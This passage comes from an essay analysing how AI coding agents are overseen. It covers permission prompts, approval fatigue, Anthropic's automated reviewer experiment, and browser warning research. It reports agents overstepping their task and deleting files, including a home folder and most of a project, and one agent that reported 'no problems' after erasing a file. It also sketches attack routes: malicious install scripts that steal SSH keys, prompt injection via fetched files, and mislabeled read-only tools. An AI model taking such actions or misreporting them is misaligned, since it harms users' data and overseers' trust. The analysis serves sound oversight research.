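Anthropic has since moved its products towards automated review. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would use an automated reviewer unless the user had chosen another default. On 22 October Anthropic added that most Claude apps would follow a week later. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

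Anthropic now tells people about the reviewer and lets Claude Code users switch it off or add rules about what it must never allow, which answers part of Michael and Roesner's criticism. But the announcement doesn't mention the "Needs approval" setting or the folder permissions that persisted in Cowork. Many users will also see far fewer prompts than the walkthroughs suggest, so their safety depends more on the reviewer and less on their own attention.

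### A prompt shows the command, not its effect

When the photographer does see a prompt, it contains `python3 setup.py`. Many Python packages have an installer called `setup.py`, so the request looks routine. Zhong and colleagues use this command as an example of an uninformative prompt, because anyone who approves it authorises whatever code the file contains.

Suppose the author of the gallery software has added a few lines to the install script that send a stranger the photographer's SSH key, a file he uses to log in to his web server without a password. The permission prompt would be identical to the one for a script without those lines. After sending the key, the script would install a working gallery as promised, so the photographer might not find out until someone took over his website.

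He could open setup.py and read it before approving, but that is a lot to expect of a photographer, and it might not be enough, since the file can run code from other files. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar attack through `cargo build`, the usual command for building a Rust program. A script inside a third-party component that the project depends on reads the user's SSH key and changes his shell settings. The agent may have no more information than the user, because it chose the command but receives only the output. In one case Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent erased a file and immediately afterwards reported that no problems had occurred.

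An agent can also write the opaque script itself. If a product allows edits inside the project without asking, the agent can write a long script and then ask permission only to run it. The request shows the user the file's name but not the contents they need to make the decision.

Commands can mislead by accident too. In another case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because the shell treats that character as shorthand for the folder. To catch the mistake, a person approving the command would have had to know the shorthand and notice that the agent had overlooked it.

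The problem is much smaller when the prompt can show the action's whole effect. A prompt for an email can show the recipient and the full text, so a user who reads it knows nearly everything about what she is approving. She learns far less about the effects of a shell command by reading it, and coding agents use shell commands constantly.

To find out how agents damage files in practice, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports on 13 products from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where developers report faults in software, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a government database of security flaws. In 158 reports, someone had suffered actual harm, while the others demonstrated an attack or pointed out a weakness. The researchers left out cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

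Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports, or 36%. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically, for example in bypass mode, so there was no real review. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, and a few reports had both problems. Harness failures contributed to 218 reports and model mistakes to 168, and many reports had more than one of these causes.

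We can't tell from these figures how often prompts fail, because people rarely file a report when a prompt works. The figures may also understate the number of uninformative prompts, since a user who approved a disguised theft may never learn of it. But they show that the weakness is real and that the damage can be permanent. Of the reports of harm and demonstrated attacks that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

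### How practitioners decide

*Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and a later survey, in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they skim. Many look for a particular clue, such as the file name (32%) or the command (25%). About 21% approve by default.

Practitioners' attention to a permission request depends on what the agent wants to do. About 77% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% look harder at unexpected requests. Nearly all (98%) are more willing to grant read-only access. More than half would never give an agent sensitive data (62%) or full administrator rights (56%).

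These are sensible rules, but people can apply them only to what the prompt shows. The photographer may be determined to keep agents away from his SSH key, but nothing in `python3 setup.py` would make him think of the key. Read-only access is also more dangerous than it sounds. It changes no files, but it can expose a password, and nobody can take a password back once a stranger has it. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the harmful incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed.

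The survey relies on self-reports from volunteers, recruited partly through Reddit and professional contacts. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. The 48% who said they read carefully may well be exaggerating a little.

The practitioners also described agents that did too much without necessarily exceeding their permissions. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it changed other projects as well. Another gave an agent full permission and found that it had created extra files and edited the project's introductory notes.

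A permission is usually broader than the task it was given for, because people don't want to write a new one each time. On Manson and O'Neill's account of consent as a waiver, a user who lets an agent edit her files gives up her objection to edits made for a particular purpose. The permission system records that the agent may edit her files but doesn't record why, so it can't distinguish the edits she wants from those she would refuse, and it allows both without asking her.

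### How standing permissions grow

People usually create a standing permission because they are tired of answering the same question. Suppose the photographer's agent tests the website every few minutes by running a small Python script. After the twentieth permission prompt, he tells it to stop asking about Python. He is thinking of the tests, but the rule also covers the gallery installer, so the agent can now run `python3 setup.py` without asking.

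A rule like this can also cancel out a stricter one. If he has blocked `rm` to stop the agent from deleting anything, the agent can still delete files through Python. Loosening a safeguard for one job can also lead to deletions the user didn't want. Zhong and colleagues found a report from a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

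According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking as of June 2026, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python and Node, which run whatever script the agent gives them. It considers the interpreter rules practically equivalent to allowing everything.

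Rules that allowed almost anything were common among users who had written rules. About half of those users had such a rule if the 5% and the 43% are shares of people with rules, and nearly all of them did if the figures are shares of all active users.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is harder to interpret because it includes both people who once stopped the prompts for a harmless test and people who never see a prompt. It is more worrying that 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. A small number of heavy users could account for many of those sessions, and some of them presumably worked on a machine or in a sandbox where an agent could do little damage. In the practitioner survey, 82% said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment.

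Anthropic published these figures while arguing for its automated reviewer, so it had a reason to choose ones that make manual approval look bad. It also has usage records that no outside researcher has. The figures cover users of one coding tool, and people who let an agent handle their email may behave differently.

These rules shouldn't be read as a considered judgement that the actions are safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and that products shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. Claude Code now partly applies this idea. While the automated reviewer is on, it suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. The rules take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

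The operating system adds another layer of permission, since an agent can reach only the files that the system lets its app open. On a Mac, the broadest of these permissions is Full Disk Access, which lets an app open mail, messages, browsing history and everything else. Apple created it with backup software in mind. *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Apple announced stricter controls in October 2026 and gave the growing autonomy of AI agents as a reason.

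In *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, Heer (2026) thinks Apple's announcement was a response to a complaint about Muse, Meta's agent. The journalist Jason Aten wrote that Muse had uploaded his messages even though he had declined to connect them. Heer finds the account confusing, and a developer who tried to reproduce it concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. If so, he had refused one permission but granted another that covered the same messages.

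In test versions of macOS 27.3, an app can ask for access to particular sensitive folders instead of the whole disk, according to Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*. The prompts also show how many emails or messages the app could reach, according to Levytam (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access*. Users learn more about the consequences from these numbers than from the name of a permission. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, welcomes the narrower options but expects experienced users like himself to click through the warnings and grant full access anyway.

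According to Apple's announcement, quoted in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026), permissions people have already granted will stay in effect. An agent that was given access to the whole disk in September will therefore keep that access after the update unless the user remembers to change the setting.

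## Approval fatigue and how it is measured

A prompt that shows the user everything she needs to know can still fail if approval fatigue has led her to stop reading prompts. She may miss a dangerous request because she is tired, as the name suggests, but also because such requests are so rare or because she is in a hurry. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing for the others. Rest may help a user who is tired from answering 200 prompts, for example, but it won't make dangerous requests any less rare.

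### Repetition, rarity and haste

Psychologists call a weakening response to something that keeps happening habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured it in everyday phone use. They built an app store, pretended to have no connection with it, and asked students to install and rank three of its apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They passed a quiz on this rule before starting, and the researchers warned them that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

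The 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five prompts a day on average. Even so, the share of risky apps they refused fell from 87% to 64%. More than a third of the prompts were risky, so the fall can't be explained by risky prompts being rare. The students also still cared about the forbidden permissions at the end, rating their concern at about 6 out of 7.

Students who saw prompts whose appearance kept changing were still refusing 76% of risky apps after three weeks, compared with 55% among those who always saw the same design. Both groups had the same chance to learn that nothing bad happened when they accepted, so the gap points to lost attention. For students who always saw the same design, each further prompt lowered the odds of a refusal by about 2.7%, a small effect that added up over the 70 or so prompts the average student saw. Refusals recovered somewhat after a day or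 more without prompts.

Habituation to other notifications can also carry over to security warnings. In the online experiment behind *The Fog of Warnings*, people who had grown used to a frequent non-security notification paid less attention to a security warning they saw only once, and were less likely to obey it. An agent's first prompt may therefore reach a user who has already learned to dismiss notifications.

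People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they are trying to find them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also occurs in trained searchers such as radiologists and airport security officers, and that most attempts to reduce it have had little success.

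Psychologists still disagree about why people miss rare targets. People who hardly ever find a target may start to demand stronger evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) examines this shift across many experiments. Their minds may also wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to this in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. With approval prompts, a user who demands stronger evidence notices that a command looks odd but approves it anyway, while a user whose mind is wandering never takes it in. Reading a command differs from searching a picture, so the percentages may not carry over, but dangerous requests are presumably rare enough for users to miss them in the same way.

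Wolfe's team tried forcing people to respond more slowly, among other things, but according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this didn't help them find more of the rare targets. Haste is therefore a separate problem, and the evidence about it for AI agents is weaker because it is self-reported. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described having three hours to deliver something and not reading anything. Another said they often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes skip or cut short their reading of an agent's reasoning, but the question combined lack of time with fatigue and information overload.

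Users' haste is easy to understand, because reviewing 300 prompts for ten seconds each takes 50 minutes, and they bought the agent to save time.

### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic has published the best-known figures on how people answer an AI agent's approval prompts. In March 2026, its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests many users are clicking by reflex.

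Users may well be approving actions without reviewing them carefully, but an approval rate can't show it. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only those 10, for an approval rate of 99.9%. Real users refuse more often. If they approve 97%, they refuse 300 actions, of which at least 290 are harmless, perhaps because they dislike the agent's approach or have changed their minds about the task. The other 10 refusals could include all of the dangerous actions or none of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't show what share of dangerous actions users catch.

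The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become more careless, Claude may have got better at proposing what they want, or the mix of users and tasks may have changed.

Anthropic also looked at plans for comparison. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently don't accept everything it proposes. But a plan contains plenty to disagree with, and users may reject one only because they would rather do the job another way. The rejection rate therefore doesn't show that they would recognise a dangerous shell command if they read it properly.

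*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests measuring whether people disagree with an agent less often over time. A decline could be a useful warning sign, but disagreement would also fall if the agent improved. To measure attention directly, researchers need approval prompts whose right answers they already know.

### The swapped prompt

In an experiment of this kind, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

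Only 143 testers refused, or 13.6%. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer, an AI model that checks actions before they run, on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused 6 that the automated reviewer allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
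|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught few of the commands that the automated reviewer missed. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the reviewer stopped alone. People refused about 15% of the commands the reviewer blocked, but only six, or 5%, of those it let through. The commands it missed may also have been harder for people to catch, although six refusals are too few to be sure. A person who saw far fewer prompts than these testers did might be a better backup.

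Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell whether about one tester in seven was reliably careful or whether everyone was careful about a seventh of the time. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to hand their approvals over to software, because if some people do read every prompt, the average doesn't describe them well. Anthropic itself wrote in March that replacing careful manual approval with the automated reviewer was "arguably a regression", and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

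The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated reviewer's results stayed about the same.

This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue that built up during the session explains only a small part of the failures. Even early in a session, about 83% of the testers approved the dangerous command. If everyone had performed as well as the early group, the overall catch rate would have been 17% instead of 13.6%. The testers may have already had the habit of clicking, as *The Fog of Warnings* would suggest, or they may not have understood the command or cared what happened to a test machine, and shorter sessions would not help with any of these.

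### How many dangerous actions get through

Take the same 10,000 prompts with 10 dangerous actions among them, and suppose that the experiment's catch rates apply:

| Who decides | Catch rate | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Person, average in the experiment | 13.6% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Person, early in a session | 17% | 1.7 | 8.3 |
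| Automated reviewer | 89% | 8.9 | 1.1 |

These are averages over many such sets of prompts. Fresh and tired people differ by about one dangerous action stopped in every ten, while the automated reviewer stops seven more than either.

An automated reviewer that catches 89% of dangerous actions offers limited protection if a single miss would be ruinous. If its mistakes are independent, its chance of stopping all 10 dangerous actions is about 31% (0.89^10), so at least one would get through more than two-thirds of the time.

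The automated reviewer would also block some harmless actions. In Anthropic's March tests on its employees' ordinary work, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions. At that rate, it would block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions here, so roughly four-fifths of its refusals would be mistakes. That would still cause much less friction than 10,000 prompts.

### How far to trust the experiment

These results come from the same announcement as the figures on standing permissions, so Anthropic had the same interest in making manual approval look bad. With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on 13.6% is about two percentage points, so chance is a minor concern. The more serious doubts are about how closely the study resembled ordinary work.

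The testers weren't working on their own code, so if they approved a command that deleted files, they risked a poor evaluation rather than the loss of their own work. Most practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* grant permission more readily in a controlled environment like the one the testers were in. The testers' catch rate may therefore be lower than it would have been on their own projects.

Other features of the study probably raised the catch rate. People tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The command was also clearly dangerous, while a real attacker would try to make it look routine. It is hard to say whether all these effects together raised or lowered the rate.

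The testers' skills also matter. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text but developers in the caption under its chart. Someone who can't read shell commands will miss a dangerous one however alert they are, so a study of people with little coding experience would partly measure knowledge instead of attention.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts either, so they may have caught some of the dangerous ones by luck. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at the same rate, their 13.6% catch rate would show some ability to recognise danger, but the 5% rate late in a session would be close to guessing.

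Some of the drop from 17% to 5% between early and late prompts could come from comparing different people, rather than from the same people getting worse. Anthropic doesn't say that it chose the moment of the swap at random, and if it didn't, the two groups may have differed from the start. Testers who click "Allow" without reading get through more prompts in an hour, so careless people could be overrepresented among those who reached 50. The two groups' tasks may also have been different.

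The experiment may also have been easier for the automated reviewer than real use is. The reviewer checks whether an action fits what the user asked for, and a dangerous command inserted into an unrelated task presumably doesn't. Claude's own mistakes are harder to spot because they are usually related to the request. When Anthropic collected 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, an earlier version of the automated reviewer missed 17% of them. In the experiment, the reviewer missed 11% and the testers missed far more than either figure.

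The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog in August 2026 that he had no doubt confirmation fatigue is real, and he agreed with Anthropic that the automated reviewer is better than constantly asking people to approve things. But he pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. His example was a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running its tests. The command looks ordinary, but the program it fetches steals the user's data. Willison couldn't see how any version of the automated reviewer would stop that, though an attentive person would probably approve the command too.

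None of these objections seems big enough to close the gap between 13.6% and 89%. To close it, people would have to do more than six times better on their own projects than they did in the study. But 13.6% shouldn't be taken as a general rate, since a different task could easily produce a very different figure.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. An AI model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how severe the harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live company database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

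Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions with the automated reviewer. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

Unlike the experiment, this comparison concerns real work and actual harm. But it covers only flagged sessions, and the rate of harm among those can differ from the rate among all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automated ones. Anthropic's percentages would then give 63 seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with the automated reviewer. The automated reviewer would have less than half the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions, but a slightly higher rate overall. These counts are invented, and the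 true ones could just as well favour the automated reviewer. To find out, we'd need to know how many sessions of each kind Anthropic started with.

Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic had told them in March that the automated reviewer was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed this advice kept manual approval for the work where an accident would score 7 or more. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious accidents even if both methods caught the same share of dangerous actions.

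### What other researchers have found

No outside group appears to have repeated the swapped-prompt experiment with an AI agent. The most similar experiment is more than a decade old. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) had people respond repeatedly to the same pop-up dialog, then changed the text in one of its fields. Some participants had seen the dialog many more times than others, and this alone cut the share who responded to the change to a third. In an earlier version of the experiment, only 14% noticed the change immediately, according to Vance and colleagues. That figure is close to Anthropic's 13.6%, probably by coincidence. The 2014 experiment supports the idea that repetition itself makes people less attentive, because the researchers deliberately varied how often participants saw the dialog.

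People did much better in a more recent study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and errands. In one version, 34 participants had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of the seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. They clearly distinguished the two, and spent only about eight seconds on each decision.

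Several things probably explain why participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. The session was short, and more than a third of the actions were ones to refuse. The prompts described each action in ordinary language. Participants had also just answered questions about when an assistant should be allowed to spend, send, delete or read things, which must have made them more alert. Some of the decisions were also matters of taste. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counted as overreach but many people would call helpful.

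Yan's results also suggest that showing people fewer prompts, with a larger share that overreach, isn't always enough to make them block more of the overreaching ones. Another 44 participants had an AI model approve the safest actions for them, so they saw only 10 prompts, including all seven that overreached. They blocked 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than the people who saw every prompt. The difference may be due to chance, or they may have assumed the model had already removed anything bad.

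*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used GitHub records to follow 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes proposed by AI agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last. Over roughly the same months, approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell.

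The agents' code may instead have improved, in which case a careful reviewer would also approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out, because they didn't measure quality directly. Their best evidence against it is that a person's own experience predicted approval, while the calendar date hardly did. If better code were the whole explanation, newcomers in July should have approved about as often as veterans. But experienced people may also have learned which jobs to give an agent. The study makes it more plausible that people habituate over months, but it covers finished code that they can examine at leisure, not prompts that hold up their work.

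Being careful with code doesn't seem to make people careful with approval prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Of all the developers, 21% said they often let agents read even passwords and other sensitive files without closely reviewing the request.

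Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users both hear about more problems and click through more prompts, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven kinds of action. These are self-reports from volunteers, and the survey can't show causation, but it gives little support to the hope that people will start reading prompts once they understand the risks.

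People can also check an agent's work and still miss the problem. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They felt about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A company therefore can't show that its users are paying attention by asking how confident they feel or counting how often they open the details. Some of the failures in this study were errors of judgement that better attention alone wouldn't have fixed.

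### When asking more often makes things worse

If users' attention runs down as prompts accumulate, a company can make its product less safe by asking them to approve more actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires. Each extra prompt gives the reviewer a chance to stop something but leaves less attention for later prompts. Past a certain point, the loss of attention outweighs the added chance to intervene, so the safest policy is to ask about only some actions.

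Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of where that point might lie. Suppose a session has 200 actions, and a dangerous one is equally likely to come anywhere. If the user catches 17% of dangerous actions during the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, she catches 8% on average. Suppose instead that a filter shows her only the 50 most suspicious actions and lets the rest run, so that she catches 17% of the dangerous actions she sees. She will then catch as many as before if the filter shows her about half of the dangerous actions.

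This assumes that repetition caused the whole drop from 17% to 5%, which the experiment doesn't establish. If it did, a fairly poor filter would be no worse than asking about everything and would save the user 150 interruptions. But more than nine in ten dangerous actions would get through with either approach.

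## Warnings and opt-ins for dangerous capabilities

A company can warn users once, before they switch on a risky feature, instead of asking them to approve each action. Approval fatigue matters less with these warnings because most people see them only a few times. But users have to decide before any specific danger has come up, much as they do with terms of service.

A company may want a warning to inform people about a risk, to deter them from taking it, or to create a record that they were told. A warning can do one of these without the others. A frightening red screen might deter half the people who see it without teaching them anything about the risk, and a company can store proof that a user clicked "I understand" even if the user didn't understand the warning.

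### Warnings on current products

A developer can start Claude Code in bypass mode by typing `claude --dangerously-skip-permissions`, a command that includes a warning in the flag's name. The first time she does this in an interactive session, a dialog asks her to accept responsibility for what Claude does without permission checks. If she declines, the program closes. If she accepts, Claude Code saves her answer and doesn't show the dialog again. Anthropic states in its documentation that bypass mode "offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions" and tells people to use it only in an isolated environment, such as a container without internet access, where Claude can't damage the rest of the computer.

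Some users of bypass mode don't see all of these warnings. The option `--permission-mode bypassPermissions` turns on the same mode without the word "dangerously". No dialog appears when a script starts Claude Code with nobody at the keyboard. A user or her employer can also write the saved answer into the settings file, so a saved answer doesn't prove that anyone read the warning.

Developers have a strong reason to ignore the warning. As Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains, someone who has to approve every file edit and shell command can't start a long task and walk away. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, so the alarming name evidently doesn't deter everyone. Even in that mode, Claude Code normally asks before running a command it recognises as deleting something like the user's whole home folder. Anthropic now lets people turn off that prompt too, with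 a setting called `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

Microsoft was more cautious when it began testing agents in Windows. According to its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the setting that enables them is off by default and only an administrator can turn it on, though it then applies to everyone who uses the computer. Microsoft warns on the same page that a prompt injection could lead an agent to steal data or install malware. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* quotes Microsoft's advice to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications".

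The dialog in Windows was much vaguer, warning that the features "may impact the performance or security of your device", according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Confirms Windows 11 Agentic Features Comes With Security Risks*. Someone who read only that might expect a slower laptop. The useful information was on the support page, which most people probably never opened.

ChatGPT's developer mode lets it use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* calls the feature "powerful but dangerous" and says it is for developers who know how to configure and test apps safely. It warns about prompt injection, mistakes that destroy data, and malicious tools that try to steal information. But anyone with an ordinary Plus subscription can turn the mode on in the settings, and OpenAI mentions no check that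 the user is a developer.

By default, ChatGPT still asks for confirmation before an action that changes something. It treats any tool not labeled read-only as able to make changes. The tool's maker supplies that label, so a dishonest maker could presumably label a harmful tool read-only and avoid the prompt. A user would have to know this to judge the risk, and she can't learn it from the phrase "powerful but dangerous".

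None of the three companies has published figures on how many people decide not to continue after seeing these warnings or what people understand after reading them. The best evidence comes from web browsers.

### What browser warnings achieved

In 2013, many security researchers believed, largely because of laboratory studies, that people ignored warnings almost automatically. Akhawe and Felt (2013) checked this against real browsing in *Alice in Warningland*, counting responses to more than 25 million warnings. The data came from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share it.

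The warnings concerned three dangers. Malware sites can infect a computer, and phishing sites trick people into handing over passwords. An SSL warning appears when the browser can't confirm that it has a secure connection to the real website, which may mean that someone is intercepting the traffic. Users clicked through these shares of the warnings:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
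| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People obeyed most malware and phishing warnings, nearly all of which were correct. Badly configured websites, by contrast, set off many false SSL warnings. People may have learned which warnings to believe, but the warnings also differed in wording and design.

The large gap between the two browsers' bypass rates for SSL warnings is harder to explain. Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one, but Akhawe and Felt doubted that this explained the gap. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took more clicks than Firefox's, and people still bypassed them more often.

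Part of the gap may arise because Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns back from one faulty site but visits another nine times. The same behavior produces a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Claude Code also saves the user's acceptance, so if she clicks through once and then runs 500 sessions in bypass mode, a count of clicks would record only one decision.

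*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie et al., 2015) describes how Google later tried to make Chrome's SSL warning easier to understand and harder to ignore. Google replaced technical terms such as "security certificate" with a short message that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. It made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to continue behind the word "Advanced".

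The team randomly showed different versions of the warning to people using test releases of Chrome, to separate the effect of the text from that of the layout. Each version appeared more than 4,000 times. People turned back 30.9% of the time with the old text and layout, 32.1% with only the text changed, and 58.3% with both changed. When Google released the full redesign to everyone, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

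The new text hardly improved people's understanding. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email risked a hacker reading their email or getting malware. Only 37.7% correctly chose the hacker with the old text, and 49.2% did with the new text, about what guessing would produce. Another question asked what a hacker might see if the warning appeared on a bank's website. With either text, only 18% picked bank statements, and most people thought that everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

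The researchers wanted people to understand the warning but settled for getting them to obey it. That is reasonable when turning back is nearly always safe and causes little inconvenience. But the researchers couldn't tell which warnings reflected real attacks, so they don't know how many attacks the redesign stopped. If most warnings were false alarms, most of the extra people who turned back gave up a harmless page.

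### What this means for AI warnings

These studies are good evidence that warnings can work. The wording of a warning might matter much less than its writers hope, but a company could probably reduce the use of bypass mode by making the safer mode the prominent choice and bypass mode harder to find.

They are also a reason not to treat a click as informed consent. Layout alone can greatly change people's decisions, so a company that makes "Enable" a large blue button could raise acceptance, just as Google lowered it. The number of people who accept would then depend partly on the designer's preference.

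The browser click-through rates themselves are a poor guide to AI warnings. Browser warnings interrupt people who are trying to reach a website, and many can go elsewhere. Someone who opens the settings to turn on developer mode has already decided she wants it, and would have to give up the feature to turn back. A malware warning also concerns one site that the browser has reason to suspect, whereas a warning about an agent covers everything it might do later. Most of those actions will be harmless, so the user is likely to conclude the warning was exaggerated.

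An AI company could improve on general warnings by warning people when it has specific evidence of danger. "This tool has asked for your saved passwords" is much more informative than "this feature carries risks", and it gives users something they can check. But a specific warning is closer to an approval prompt, so it shares the problems of repetition and missing information.

### The people who click through

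A warning works best on cautious people, who were already less likely to cause an accident. Suppose 1,000 developers see a warning about bypass mode. If they all went ahead, 900 would run the agent in a container and 100 would run it on a laptop full of company passwords. The warning deters 600 of the careful developers but only 10 of the reckless ones. That is 61% of everyone who saw it, but 90% of the reckless developers still use the mode, and their share of its users rises from 10% to 23%.

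Those figures are invented, but Akhawe and Felt found hints of a similar pattern. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, even though using Linux doesn't protect anyone from phishing. Users of Chrome's earliest test versions clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, more than twice the rate for users of the ordinary version. Akhawe and Felt suggest that more technically skilled people may be more willing to take risks.

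The pattern wasn't consistent, though. Windows users clicked through Chrome's malware warnings more often than Linux users, and people on Firefox's earliest test version obeyed malware warnings about as often as everyone else. The researchers inferred skill from people's software rather than measuring it. Some experts may click through because they correctly judge that they are safe, as a developer with a well-isolated container might.

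The problem is worse when the danger comes from what the user intends to do. A warning may still persuade a developer who is reckless with her own laptop that she could lose her files. But a warning that a model could help someone break into other people's computers will not deter a user who wants to do that, and he may even take it as confirmation that the product suits his purpose.

Asking a user who intends harm to state his purpose doesn't help much, because lying takes him no longer than telling the truth. A tick-box that says "I am a security professional" stops people who are unwilling to lie, and it might help a company or prosecutor show later that he lied.

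### Applying for access

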